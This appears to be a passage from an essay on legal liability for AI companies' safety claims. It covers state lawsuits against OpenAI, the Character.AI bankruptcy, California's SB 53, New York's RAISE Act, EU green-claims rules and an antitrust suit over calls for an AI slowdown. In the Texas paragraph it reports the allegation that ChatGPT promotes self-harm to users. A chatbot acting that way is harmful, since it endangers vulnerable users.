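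In its suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, Florida brought ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. It wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*) and an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case reached federal court, but by mid-September a judge there had sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

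Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". The attorney general, Ken Paxton, wants the court to keep minors off the product and require OpenAI to get each new model approved by a court-appointed evaluator. Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose chatbot competes with OpenAI's, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexualised images. The choice of target may be political, but that doesn't affect whether the allegations are correct. No court had ruled on them when Texas filed. Arizona has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney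 General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

"Built with safety in mind" would be a weak basis for a case by itself. OpenAI could answer that the phrase is true, since people at the company did work on safety, or that it is puffery. The states have a better argument if they can show that OpenAI knew of particular dangers and did not disclose them while it reassured parents. Such a case would resemble the one against Cruise, and the assurance would matter mainly because it made the omission misleading.

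Voluntary safeguards may offer little protection when a company runs out of money, as Character.AI's case shows. The chatbot company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and two days later 40 attorneys general notified the court of their concerns. They said the company had marketed its service as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had recently restricted what minors could do on the service. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, explains that the states worry these limits are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. In their notice, the states reserve the right to object to a sale. The notice is neither a lawsuit nor a finding that the company broke the law.

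### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates what AI companies say about catastrophic risk. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage it, or whether they are complying with their framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

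Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager would therefore fall outside that definition. The word "materially" may also let a company argue that an assurance is puffery.

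The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore called for extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied. Fortune reported at the time that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

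New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under both laws, companies choose most of the words in their frameworks. The European Union regulates environmental claims more strictly. Since 27 September 2026, a directive adopted in 2024 has barred companies from telling consumers that a product is "green" or "environmentally friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for instance through an official ecolabel. A company that makes a claim about its future environmental performance must have a public, realistic plan with measurable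 targets and dates, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress.

An equivalent ban on the claim "safe AI" would be hard to write, because no ecolabel for AI safety exists and researchers disagree about what one should measure. The rule on future claims would be easier to adapt to AI. It covers most of what makes a commitment checkable (an act, a deadline, a measure and an outside checker), and regulators could apply it without deciding how safe a model is. They would only need to establish whether a company that says "we will make our models safer" has published a plan that an independent party can check.

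### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Some argue that because companies can be sued over precise promises but not vague ones, their lawyers will remove the precision. The Norfolk Southern order supports only the claim about vague promises. A listed company can tell investors that safety is its way of life with almost no legal risk, whatever it is doing at the time.

The puffery rule also rests on the assumption that no sensible person relies on such statements, but research on advertising casts doubt on this. People do think better of companies after reading green claims, and Boeing's investors had found analysts who believed its reassurances. Investors may be more sceptical than shoppers, but judges apply the legal standard of a "reasonable investor" without measuring what actual investors believe.

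Defence lawyers Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) observe in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* that phrases such as "we believe" helped the software company GitLab get a case dismissed. They expect companies to respond by using "broader, less precise descriptions" of their AI, a trend they call unfortunate. Their main evidence is the Cruise ruling, in which the technical term "Level 4" withstood legal challenge but "fully driverless" did not, although they think the two expressed essentially the same idea.

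The court gave a different reason in its ruling. GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained that "fully driverless" meant no safety driver in the car, and this precise definition helped them because it was true. The "Level 4" claims went forward against Cruise and two of its executives because the investors had evidence that the cars didn't meet the standard and that those executives had seen the data. Norfolk Southern likewise won on its statements about its safety committee because the committee existed. The legal risk in these cases came from precise statements that were false, so a company that checks its facts has much less to fear from being precise.

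Nor does breaking a precise promise amount to securities fraud. US law gives listed companies a safe harbour for statements about the future, which can protect them if they add meaningful warnings or if the plaintiffs can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The judge used it to dismiss several of Boeing's "we will" statements. An AI company that promised test results by 1 March and published them in April would generally be safe from investors unless it had never meant to meet the date. (The safe harbour does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so OpenAI could not rely on it in the offering it has postponed.)

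Consumer law gives companies less protection for both firm commitments and vague assurances. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, so a firm commitment to users creates some risk. A vague assurance isn't fully protected either, as the Wyndham case showed, and the suits by Florida and Texas may show how far states can use one against a company. A win based mainly on what OpenAI left out would give companies a reason to say more about known dangers, while a win based on "Built with safety in mind" would give them a reason to drop the slogan.

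Under SB 53, the largest developers can no longer avoid publishing a framework, but they can still decide how much to promise in it. They must follow what they write, so the attorney general could enforce any exact threshold, while a phrase such as "where appropriate" leaves room for argument. OpenAI's first defence against the Midas Project was that its own text was unclear. A company can also put its firmest promises in a voluntary policy instead of the document the law covers, though a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would be illegal in either place.

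Legislators could reduce this incentive by naming the facts that a framework must contain, such as the date of each test, the threshold it used and who can overrule the result. Breach notices give some support for this. Almost all the Maryland letters named the types of data exposed, as the law required, but many left out dates, which it did not require. A required fact can be trivial, but legislators rather than the company would choose it.

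Nobody has compared AI companies' wording before and after these laws and rulings, so the effect on their language is still a prediction. Safety assurances were also common long before AI lawsuits were a concern, and some of their vagueness would surely remain without the legal risk.

### The antitrust suit over calls to slow down

Companies can also be sued for publicly supporting action on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

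US antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade. Customers can sue if they get a worse product because competitors agreed to hold back, but they have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest they coordinated it. Four chief executives could each support a slowdown without coordinating, because each is worried or knows that the public is worried. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even when the rules would benefit them.

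The antitrust risk of a safety statement depends on whether it is conditional on what competitors do. "Safety is our highest priority" proposes nothing to a competitor, and a company that pauses its own releases whatever others do, as Anthropic did in November, doesn't need anyone's agreement. "We will slow down if our competitors do" is riskier, because a plaintiff can describe it as an offer and a rival's similar statement as acceptance. Yet AI companies have been moving towards conditional promises, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little.

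Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety discussions are lawful without letting companies agree on prices or release dates in the name of safety.
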